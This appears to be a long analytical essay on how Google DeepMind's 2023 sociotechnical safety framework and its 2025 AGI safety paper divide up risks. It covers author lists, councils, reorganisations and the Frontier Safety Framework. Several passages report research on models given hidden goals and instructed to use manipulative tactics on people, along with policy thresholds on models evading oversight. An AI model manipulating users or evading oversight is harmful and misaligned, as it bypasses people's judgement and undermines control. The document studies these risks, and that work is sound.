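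Shah and colleagues' forecast adds to this doubt. They think AI could accelerate its own development until people have "very little calendar time" to react. They also cite Moorhouse and MacAskill, who give better than even odds that AI will bring at least a century of technological progress within a decade. For technical risks, their answer is to use AI to speed up safety research too, but it is harder to see how AI would speed up a treaty or a change in social norms.

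Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their scenario, each change reinforces the next, but people who see their position weakening may organise against it. If they do, society has a better chance of changing course, though their resistance could cause serious conflict. Jedlička's argument draws on the history of earlier technologies, which may be a poor guide if AI removes the need for human labour.

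The two definitions diverge when many systems cause harm quickly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) recounts how, in the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms affected one another in ways that were hard to predict and helped to briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off share values. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the crash as a case of network effects and destabilising dynamics. If correcting any one algorithm would not have prevented the crash, it meets the counterfactual test. But it happened far too fast to leave plenty of time for a response. It also does not fit the definition of a mistake well, because a mistake is harm caused directly by one system's outputs.

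Conversely, a slow harm can fail the counterfactual test. If everyone takes moral advice from one AI assistant, their values may become fixed over many years without anyone intending it, but the assistant's developer might still be able to prevent this on its own. A dictatorship that survives through AI surveillance arguably fits neither definition, since the dictator intends it and might be able to end it. If the dictator's government built the AI, the harm is not misuse either, because misuse goes against the developer's intent.

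It can also be unclear what counts as changing one system. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents running on GPT models choose a route. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

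Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but this would have done little for the others. The harm therefore looks structural if "one system" means one agent, but less so if it means a model that many agents share, because its developer could change them all at once. The person who wrote the warning could also have left it out. Shah and colleagues do not settle which of these changes should count.

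These problems with the definitions make it difficult to tell exactly what the plan excludes. They do not make the paper inconsistent, since it says that its risk areas overlap and leave gaps.

### The reasons for excluding structural risks

Shah and colleagues give four reasons:

1. Structural risks form a much larger category than the others, and each one often needs its own approach.
2. Reducing them often takes new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for an AI developer to address.
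3. Deciding what counts as a solution may require a broad political discussion.
4. A single technical solution is unlikely to work for all or most of them.

None of these reasons implies that structural risks are improbable or unimportant, and Shah and colleagues call them serious.

The most convincing reason for the exclusion is the need for political discussion. People disagree, for instance, about how much of the economy AI should run, and an AI company that settled the question alone would be making a decision that belongs to everyone. This is a reason for a company not to impose a solution, but it could still study the problem or suggest options.

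The need for separate approaches is a weaker reason for leaving out the whole category. Biological attacks and cyberattacks also require different defences, and the plan covers both. Shah and colleagues even propose measures outside the company to protect society from misuse, such as looking for signs of new pandemics in waste water, helping power companies fix software flaws, and building tools against scams and misinformation. They could have listed first steps for structural risks too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some, including tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

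A footnote in the 2025 paper extends the exclusion to most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", which Shah and colleagues classify as structural risks. They take the term from Critch and Krueger, who used it in 2020 for the problem of keeping many AI systems in line with the interests of many people. For example, two assistants can each serve their own user faithfully and still cause problems when they interact. Many researchers consider this part of alignment, but the paper's section on misalignment mostly leaves it out.

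*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested small versions of this problem. In one simulation, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent serving everyone, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams with a separate agent for each researcher achieved 30% when the agents could exchange messages and 7% when they could not.

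Some remedies worked well. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment, and someone had to rebook the patient who lost the slot. The Claude Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5% of cases, and in 95.3% when the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. A single agent serving all the patients without these instructions did both in 84.3% of cases.

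Different settings needed different remedies, which supports the claim that structural risks require separate approaches. For example, a team leader helped the agents that shared a computing budget. But none of these remedies required new institutions, and a developer or the operator of a shared platform could adopt many of them. The simulations involved at most a few dozen agents and nothing close to severe harm, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer could slow a change across a whole economy.

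### Why mistakes are out of scope too

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them, but exclude structural risks because they think these need norms and institutions that do not yet exist. Dragan and colleagues call mistakes "accidents" in their summary for the public.

Mistakes involve no adversary searching for ways around the safeguards. Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other standard practices have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. They briefly describe four remedies. Developers can make AI systems more capable, since many mistakes come from a lack of skill or information, and keep them out of situations where a few wrong actions would be disastrous. They can also check each action before the system carries it out, as was done for one AI system that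 cooled data centres, and release a system in stages, beginning where errors matter least.

Shah and colleagues identify two settings in which a mistake might still cause severe harm. An AI system doing scientific research could develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Armed forces could put an unreliable system in charge of something with extreme stakes for fear of falling behind a rival.

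The military case weakens the argument for excluding mistakes. One of the four remedies is to keep AI away from the most dangerous decisions, but competition between states could prevent them from doing so. Shah and colleagues associate that kind of pressure with structural risk. The assumption that mistakes are manageable therefore depends partly on someone managing structural risk, which the plan also excludes.

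### Who takes over the work?

Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and describe governance as at least as important. They also expect their research to help with structural risks indirectly. For example, a government might want to ban AI assistants from manipulating their users. "Manipulating" is hard to define precisely, and the ban would achieve little if developers could not train a model to follow it. Better alignment techniques would let regulators set important but vague standards like this one.

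Shah and colleagues leave some decisions to others, including where to draw the line for severe harm and what would count as a solution to a structural risk. They leave developing solutions to "future work", but do not name a regulator, research institute or Google DeepMind team that should do it. They also set no timetable and do not specify what information the company would share.

Dragan and colleagues write that international coordination on governance is critical, and that AGI safety research complements the company's other work on issues such as harmful content, bias and transparency. That other work may cover many harms below the severity threshold, but it does not obviously cover a gradual loss of human control.

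There was also little sign that AI companies had taken up the wider problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found no papers in its collection that were mainly about the safety of interacting AI systems. According to the paper, this understates the companies' efforts, since DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multiple agents.

Plenty of time to counteract a risk is useful only if somebody uses it. The plan gives that job to nobody in particular.

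### Does the focus on severe harm distract from present harm?

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does. They wrote this position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They criticise the wider debate about AGI and do not discuss Google DeepMind's plan.

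Loi and colleagues mainly criticise longtermism, the view that the distant future should dominate decisions made today. If an analyst multiplies even a 1% chance of human extinction by an almost endless number of future lives, the result outweighs any harm to people now. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal judgements about events without precedent, and that the calculation cannot account for rights and dignity. They also think the focus on the distant future suits AI companies, because distant catastrophes do not threaten current profits.

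Shah and colleagues focus on severe risks because nobody can safely wait to observe them first. That reason does not depend on this calculation, since it would hold even if they counted only people alive today. They also expect other risks to receive attention through monitoring and gradual release. They can therefore answer the charge that only a questionable calculation could justify special treatment for severe harm, but they do not show that present harms receive enough money and staff.

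The evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts from current harms is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of existential risk has driven investment in AI; ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

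For a company, the distribution of staff and money matters more than public opinion. In an informal review of job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025, Loi and colleagues found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. The review did not include Google DeepMind.

Another objection from Loi and colleagues applies more directly to the exclusion of structural risks. They suspect that analysts favour dangers with short, simple causes over those with long causal chains. In one such chain, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a later catastrophe. They acknowledge that researchers would need to test whether this bias exists.

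Kasirzadeh, as summarised by Jedlička, makes the related argument that manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other lesser harms could accumulate until society is too weak to withstand a shock. Each harm might be too small to count as severe, even if their combined effect was catastrophic. A plan built around individual severe "incidents" could miss that combined effect.

Some structural risks also require action before the evidence is conclusive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a gradual loss of human control could become effectively irreversible, and that economic growth could hide it until then. If they are right, "observe and mitigate" would fail for this risk too, and the case for excluding it from a developer's plan would depend on whether the developer can do anything useful about it.

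## Does the difference follow the line between DeepMind's teams?

The 2023 framework lists 13 authors and the 2025 AGI safety paper lists 30, with no names in common. This fits the explanation that separate teams wrote about their own specialities. However, both papers give only Google DeepMind as the affiliation, so the lists don't show who belongs to which team. They also don't show whether the two groups knew and used each other's work. Joint papers, citations and the company's internal structure help to answer that question.

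### What the author lists show

Two author lists from a large company may have no names in common by chance. If lists of 13 and 30 authors were drawn at random from 1,000 researchers, they would share about 0.4 authors on average (13 × 30 / 1,000) and would have nobody in common about two times in three. If the pool held only 100 researchers, they would share about four on average, and the chance of no overlap would fall below 1%. Both pool sizes are invented, but the comparison matters because the real pool is probably much smaller than the whole company, since both papers are about safety.

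The 2021 taxonomy is a more realistic comparison. Six of its 23 authors also co-wrote the 2023 framework: Laura Weidinger, Maribeth Rauh, Conor Griffin, Lisa Anne Hendricks, William Isaac and Iason Gabriel. Only one of the 23, Zachary Kenton, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The taxonomy and the framework clearly belong to one line of research, although more than half of the 2023 authors were new to it.

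The acknowledgements suggest the same thing. Weidinger and colleagues thanked 22 people for feedback on and contributions to the 2023 framework, and none of them later co-wrote the AGI safety paper.

The two groups had divided up the subject at least once before. Weidinger and colleagues left risks from much more advanced AI out of the taxonomy and referred readers to research on existential risk and AI safety. One of the two works they cited was a 2021 paper led by Kenton, who also helped write the taxonomy, so someone at DeepMind was already working on the subject that the taxonomy left out. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work on structural risk, including Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, but they do not point to a colleague looking for solutions.

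Another of the taxonomy's authors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at both DeepMind and the University of Toronto, later argued that lesser harms could add up to a catastrophe. So the people who wrote about social harms in 2021 did not all go on to treat severe and everyday harms as separate subjects.

### Researchers who worked with both groups

The two groups look less separate in the papers their members wrote with other people. Jonathan Uesato, an author of the taxonomy, worked with several future authors of the AGI safety paper on how to stop AI systems from tampering with the feedback that trains them, and on how a system can learn the wrong goal from correct instructions. In 2023, members of both groups contributed to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper led by Toby Shevlane.

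The closest link is *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), which described how Google DeepMind had evaluated its Gemini models. Four of its 19 authors had co-written the 2023 framework, and three later co-wrote the AGI safety paper.

| Joint work | Contributors from the 2021 or 2023 paper include | Contributors from the 2025 paper include |
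|---|---|---|
| Paper on tampering with feedback (2020) | Jonathan Uesato | Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Shane Legg |
| Paper on learning the wrong goal (2022) | Jonathan Uesato, Zachary Kenton | Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) | Nahema Marchal | Sebastian Farquhar |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2024) | Laura Weidinger, Will Hawkins, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac | Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho, Allan Dafoe |

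Other links are looser. Alex Kaskasoli, whom Weidinger and colleagues thanked for help with the 2023 framework, later worked on tests for dangerous capabilities with Krakovna and David Lindner, both core contributors to the AGI safety paper.

The 2024 report is the best evidence against the simple explanation that two teams worked in isolation and happened to publish different views. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people often treat AI safety and AI ethics as distinct fields, but that collaboration between research groups had greatly helped their evaluations. They urged researchers to work together "rather than operating in silos". Farquhar and Ho were coauthors of the report and core contributors to the AGI safety paper a year later.

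Joint work on evaluation does not prove that the groups agreed on who should handle structural risks. People can design tests for Gemini together without discussing how to respond if AI gradually takes over an economy. Three people are also a small share of the 2025 paper's 30 authors.

### Allan Dafoe's part

Dafoe's career connects the two subjects more directly than anyone else's. In 2019 he helped bring the idea of structural risk into AI policy. In 2024 he shared senior authorship of the report on evaluating Gemini with Isaac, who had co-written the 2023 framework. In 2025 he signed the AGI safety paper, which excludes structural risks.

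At least one of the 2025 paper's authors therefore knew the idea thoroughly, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the exclusion. Dafoe could also sign the paper without contradicting his 2019 article, since someone who worries about wider pressures could reasonably think that a paper on technical safeguards is the wrong place to deal with them. But a plan limited to misuse and misalignment focuses largely on the last step before a harm, which the article warned against.

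Dafoe's name on the paper does not show that he chose its scope. Shah and colleagues mark 23 of the 30 authors as core contributors, and Dafoe is not among them. A senior researcher may sign a long paper because he advised on part of it or supports its general aim.

### What the 2025 paper cites

If the two groups had ignored each other, the AGI safety paper would cite little of the sociotechnical group's work. Shah and colleagues do not cite the 2021 taxonomy, the shorter 2022 taxonomy, the 2023 framework or the 2024 report. Their reference list has no entry under Weidinger, the first author of all four. They also do not cite Rauh's later conference paper on gaps in safety evaluation. They do cite the study of Gopher, the language model that DeepMind announced on the same day as the 2021 taxonomy.

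However, they cite several newer papers by members of the same group:

- Marchal and colleagues (2024) classified the ways in which people misuse generative AI, using real cases.
- Manzini and colleagues (2024) asked when users are justified in trusting an advanced AI assistant.
- Summerfield and colleagues (2024) examined how advanced AI might affect democracy.

Gabriel is an author of all three. Five of the 13 people who wrote the 2023 framework worked on at least one of them.

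Shah and colleagues therefore knew some of the group's research and found it useful. They used its work on particular problems but did not take up or dispute its general argument that testing the parts is not enough, so there is no debate between the two papers on the point where they seem furthest apart.

The AGI safety paper is mainly about mitigation, and authors usually cite the work they need, which partly explains the missing citations. But its plan against misuse starts with a capability test, and a discussion of the 2023 framework would have fitted naturally there, if only to say why such a test is enough for misuse. The framework itself accepts that a capability test is almost enough for some dangers, such as malware.

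The 2023 framework and the AGI safety paper also both cite *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Weidinger and colleagues listed it among the existing classifications of AI risks, and so treated work on extreme dangers as part of their own field. If the difference followed the line between teams, the papers would be expected to draw on different research. Their main arguments do, but some of their sources overlap.

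### Two councils with different remits

Google DeepMind has separate internal councils for different kinds of safety question. Its AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads that council and co-wrote the AGI safety paper. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its work on AI. When Dragan and colleagues described the two councils in April 2025, the co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. Neither co-wrote the AGI safety paper.

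The councils already divided their work before that paper appeared. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the Responsibility and Safety Council is a panel of senior experts that reviews work on ethical and safety grounds, while the AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks. Both can ask researchers to investigate a problem. For example, reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed that the company needed better ways to measure discrimination. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed new ones.

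This structure is a good explanation for one of the 2025 paper's limits, the restriction of its plan to severe harm. A council for extreme risks already existed alongside one with a broader remit, so Shah and colleagues could reasonably expect others at DeepMind to deal with offensive answers or biased images.

The council structure explains much less about the exclusion of structural risks. The councils divide their work mainly by how serious a risk is, whereas Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because of how they arise and what it would take to reduce them. If people gradually lost control of their economies and governments to AI, the result could be as extreme as any attack or accident, so the danger would belong with Legg's council if severity decided the matter. But the paper, which Legg co-wrote, excludes it, and the published descriptions of the Responsibility and Safety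 Council do not assign it to that council either.

Dragan and colleagues write that the councils work closely together and that the Responsibility and Safety Council's reviews include AGI research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described that council as working across teams to monitor emerging risks and review ethics and safety assessments. Both accounts come from the company, and they describe the councils' purpose without showing how often the councils changed a decision. Still, Google DeepMind had a forum where someone could have asked who should work on structural risks.

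Separate authors are consistent with both a planned division of labour and a lack of coordination. To tell which it was, one would need evidence that structural risks had been assigned to a team, such as a passage in the AGI safety paper naming the team responsible or a research plan in which another team takes them on. Dragan and colleagues' remark that AGI safety research complements the company's other responsibility work is too general to show this.

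### Reorganisations and departures

Google has moved its responsibility staff several times since the 2023 merger, so the division between the teams has changed. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people who build the models. The company had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department, where it was spending more on AI testing.

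When the AGI safety paper came out a year later, researchers in this field could therefore have been in at least two parts of Google. A division of labour might have extended beyond Google DeepMind, which makes it harder to trace through the author lists of the laboratory's papers. The 2024 move also brought more responsibility staff into the laboratory, so it does not suggest that the two kinds of work were becoming more separate at that point.

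Some of the 2025 paper's authors have left DeepMind. Vladimir Mikulik had left by the time it appeared. Alex Turner, another core contributor, resigned in 2026 over an agreement between Google and the Pentagon. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months pressing for stronger restrictions and said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance by AI. Around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement.

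Turner's resignation shows that one of the people who worked on the AGI safety paper's technical safeguards also cared strongly about how governments use AI, though it was not a protest against the paper's scope. The paper lists AI surveillance that keeps dictatorships in power as a structural risk. A researcher's choice of subject is therefore a poor guide to which dangers they take seriously.

Larger changes followed in August 2026. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Employees told Fortune that the reshuffle pulled the laboratory closer to the rest of Google (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

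News from later that month bears more directly on research into AI's effects on people. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy.

This happened about 17 months after the AGI safety paper appeared, so it cannot explain what Shah and colleagues left out. But the team's duties partly show how the company had organised its work until then. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item based on Erin Woo's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, lists two of the team's duties: testing Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and studying the psychological effects of chatbots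 on their users.

The first of these tasks addresses severe misuse, which is central to the AGI safety paper. The second is what the 2023 framework calls human interaction evaluation. One team did both, so the division between the two papers did not match the division between departments. The 2023 framework's authors may not all have been in this team, because some research groups stayed in Google DeepMind. Some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to those groups, but managers turned them down.

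Google says the move will let its responsibility teams work more closely together and so do more to shape the safety of its models and products. Another argument for the move starts from the AGI safety paper. If structural risks call for new norms and institutions, a department that deals with governments is better placed than a team of engineers to help create them.

The team's staff told managers they were worried that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini developers were building. Both concerns matter for research on social effects. A department that lobbies for Google has an interest in how findings about the company's products look to governments, and researchers who learn about a new model late have less chance to study its effects before the public starts using it.

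## Has DeepMind's view changed since 2023?

The published record from 2024 to mid-2026 shows no clear sign that Google DeepMind stopped treating effects on society as part of safety. There is no clear case of the researchers behind the 2023 framework dropping the subject or retracting their argument, or of the company narrowing its safety policy. Several of the researchers repeated their argument in 2024, Weidinger helped run large experiments on manipulation, and the company added manipulation to its policy on severe risks. However, that policy has no threshold for structural risks, and the experiments study people one at a time.

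The 2023 framework was a research paper on how people should evaluate AI, and it did not bind Google DeepMind to follow it. The Frontier Safety Framework is company policy. If the policy is narrower than the paper, the reason may be that the company never adopted everything its researchers proposed. Finding a change requires comparing later research with earlier research, and later policy with earlier policy.

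### The argument in 2024

In their 2024 report on testing Gemini, Weidinger and colleagues repeated the 2023 case for evaluating more than the model itself. They wanted more studies of users, and "system-level methods" to assess effects on society, the economy and the environment.

They also argued for studying established harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and dangers to children, together with emerging risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. The team found that both need much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions.

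The 2023 advice to separate tests for developers from tests for the public had become practice by then. The Gemini teams ran development evaluations repeatedly to help improve the model. Before a release decision, they ran assurance evaluations with prompts the developers had not seen.

The teams' tests were narrower than the ones they had argued for. They mainly scored Gemini's answers, often with fixed benchmarks that software could mark, such as a multiple-choice test for bias. Human testers also tried to provoke harmful answers, changing their approach during the conversation. The company's rules for the model covered areas such as hate speech, factual accuracy and harassment. Weidinger and colleagues described harmful outputs as early indicators of harm that might follow.

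Earlier releases suggested that people would ask about medical topics, jobs and current affairs, so the teams paid particular attention to those answers. They also assessed Gemini's possible impact before its launch. But most of the testing described in the report belongs to the capability layer of the 2023 framework. The gap between what the researchers recommended and what the company mostly tested already existed a year before the AGI safety paper, so a similar gap in 2025 is weak evidence that DeepMind's view has changed.

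The researchers' interest in society continued to grow in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, examines AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. It covers the technology, then the relationship between user and assistant, and finally the effects of assistants spreading through society. The last part covers cooperation, unequal access, misinformation, the economy and the environment. The researchers addressed their recommendations to policymakers and the public as well as to researchers and developers, so they did not expect developers to handle these effects alone.

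### How a social harm becomes a capability test

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and it concerned severe risks from the start. It is built around "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards.

In September 2025, five months after the AGI safety paper appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its policy on severe risks. The 2021 taxonomy and the 2023 framework had already covered the subject. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

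The broad worry is that AI could weaken people's ability to make up their own minds. A developer cannot measure that directly before releasing a model, so it has to turn the worry into something it can test:

1. **Find a route to severe harm.** For example, someone might use a chatbot to push large numbers of people towards a damaging decision.
2. **Identify the ability that the route requires.** Google DeepMind chose the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations.
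3. **Test for it.** Researchers have people talk to the model and measure whether their beliefs and choices change.
4. **Set an alert.** If the results suggest that a model may be approaching the critical level, staff analyse the danger and plan a response.

With this method, an experiment with a few thousand people can give a developer results early enough to change the model or delay its release.

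The harmful manipulation threshold covers only part of the original harm. Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so the threshold concerns people who exploit the model's abilities. It doesn't cover millions of people gradually adopting the same opinions because they consult the same assistant, since nobody has misused it. The threshold also requires harm on a severe scale, so a chatbot that pressures some users into poor purchases could do real damage and still fall far below it.

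Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Shah and colleagues similarly expected plenty of time to counteract structural risks.

### What the manipulation experiments found

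*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the experiments behind this part of Gemini 3 Pro's safety testing. Weidinger is one of its 12 authors. The study is a clear example of what the 2023 framework calls human interaction evaluation.

The team define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. For example, a salesperson who invents a deadline to stop a customer thinking is manipulating them, while one who explains a pension's fees is persuading them. The researchers count the attempt itself as harmful because it disrespects the person's judgement, and any damaging change in belief or behaviour as a further harm. They therefore measured separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds.

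They ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Cards:** Participants read information cards that favoured one side, without using AI.
- **A hidden goal:** Participants talked to a model that had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The researchers told it not to deceive them or invent false information.
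- **A hidden goal and manipulation:** Participants talked to a model that also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, sometimes by giving up part of a bonus payment. The researchers had made up the charities, investment funds and food supplements, and told participants so at the end.

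| Topic | What participants decided | Result compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy, sign a petition and donate | Both models changed more people's views and led more people to agree to sign, but had no clear effect on donations |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one, and whether to invest a bonus | Both models changed more people's choices and led more people to invest the bonus |
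| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer, and whether to pay for a trial | The model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences, while the other model strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did |

The model's use of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the model's goal, while attacks on another group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These last results are only correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons it made.

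A test of the model's replies alone would have missed that both versions changed people's opinions about as much. A developer who counted manipulative sentences might conclude that the first version was more than three times as dangerous. The 8.8% figure also shows that a model with a hidden goal may use manipulative tactics without being told to, so a company could cause this unintentionally by setting up a chatbot to promote its own products.

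Results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. The models had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test models for manipulation in the countries and situations where people will use them. These results support the 2023 argument about context. They also make a single capability threshold harder to apply, because a model could cross it in one country but not in another.

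The experiments are limited as a test of severe harm because the researchers could not ethically cause it, so they measured small decisions in artificial settings. The cards were also one-sided and seem to have been unusually persuasive in the health studies, which may have made the models look weaker there. The team could not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, so some of the changes of mind they measured may have come from the model's good arguments.

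Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partially addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. They note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm, and they designed the experiment partly as an indicator of that risk. But the study does not supply other information needed to add up individual effects, such as how many people use the model, how long the effect lasts and whether other sources counteract it.

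The experiments are strong evidence that the research continued. The team's list of manipulative tactics comes from a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, who included contributors to both the 2023 framework and the AGI safety paper. The results also had a practical use, since Google DeepMind (2026) linked the study to the new threshold. The study is much weaker evidence that the company had begun to measure effects on society as a whole.

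### Research on groups of AI agents

Other DeepMind researchers took up structural risks more directly after the AGI safety paper appeared. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warned that if AI agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another faster than people can supervise them, the resulting economy could become unstable and increase inequality. They suggested measures including auctions that share resources fairly and systems for holding agents accountable. Gabriel, who helped write the 2021 taxonomy and the 2023 framework, was a co-author.

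Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues went further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argued that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with different skills, rather than in one very capable system. In roughly the same way, a company can build an aircraft even though no employee knows how to make every part. Developers who examined each agent separately could miss what the group could do. The team proposed controlled markets for agents, with audits, records of each agent's reputation and human oversight.

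This work addresses the kind of problem that Shah and colleagues had set aside eight months earlier, which is some evidence that Google DeepMind as a whole had not lost interest in structural risks. But both papers are mainly proposals and do not measure the effects of any Google product. Publishing research on a danger also does not show that a company has changed how it decides to release models.

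### What the company's policy covers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed four areas where the company thought severe risks were most likely to arise: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also took an exploratory approach to misalignment. The April 2026 version of the policy keeps these areas.

| Area | What a model would have to do to reach the threshold |
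|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour in important situations enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale |
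| Faster AI research | Contribute to AI progress that is substantially faster than in the past |
| Automated AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Stealth and awareness of its situation | Be able to avoid basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |

Unlike the other thresholds, the one for faster AI research concerns something that has happened, rather than something a model can do in a test. Google DeepMind may use evidence about its own rate of progress to judge whether a model has reached it. This threshold is closer to a systemic measure than the others are, but it covers only one activity, and the company is mainly interested in the dangers that faster progress could create.

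In the policy, Google DeepMind writes that AI able to speed up AI research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which might make misuse, misalignment and structural risks more severe. Its remedies are still measures a developer can apply to its models, such as monitoring them, limiting what they can do and preventing theft. The policy sets no separate threshold for, say, the share of important decisions that people have handed over to AI. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), likewise notes that the company's policy does not cover mistakes or multi-agent structural risks.

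Google DeepMind broadened the policy in one respect in 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, misalignment and AI research. The company has not set one for manipulation, although it may add more levels. A tracked level for manipulation would bring the policy closer to the everyday harms that Weidinger and colleagues study.

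Under the policy, Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the tracked or critical levels. None of these levels concerns wages, so if economists found that earlier Gemini models had reduced translators' wages, that finding would not delay the next model under these rules. The company monitors its models after release, but for this policy it looks mainly for incidents related to the risks in the table.

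Another rule is a particular problem for structural risks. When Google DeepMind judges a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a new release may add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, each can correctly find that its own model adds little danger while the total grows.

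Google DeepMind recognises part of this problem, writing that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. But the policy sets out what Google DeepMind will do and cannot bind its rivals.

Google DeepMind describes the policy as a complement to Google's wider responsibility practices, which deal with other risks and may cover what the policy omits. According to Shah, staff test for present-day harms before every launch, for example by checking whether a model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah said that the company would not launch a model if the results were bad enough. Google DeepMind has therefore not limited safety to catastrophes, but in these tests staff are testing what a model writes rather than what happens to society after people start using it.

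As of April 2026, a year after the AGI safety paper appeared, Google DeepMind's policy still referred readers to it for the company's safeguards against misuse and misalignment. The policy offered no new plan for the structural risks that the paper excluded. The company's responsibility team later moved to Google's global affairs organisation, which could affect this work.

### What Rohin Shah said

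Rohin Shah, the AGI safety paper's lead author and Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, discussed the plan in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. The interview was recorded on 4 December 2025 and came out in 2026. Shah stressed that the opinions were "mine alone" and did not represent Google or Google DeepMind.

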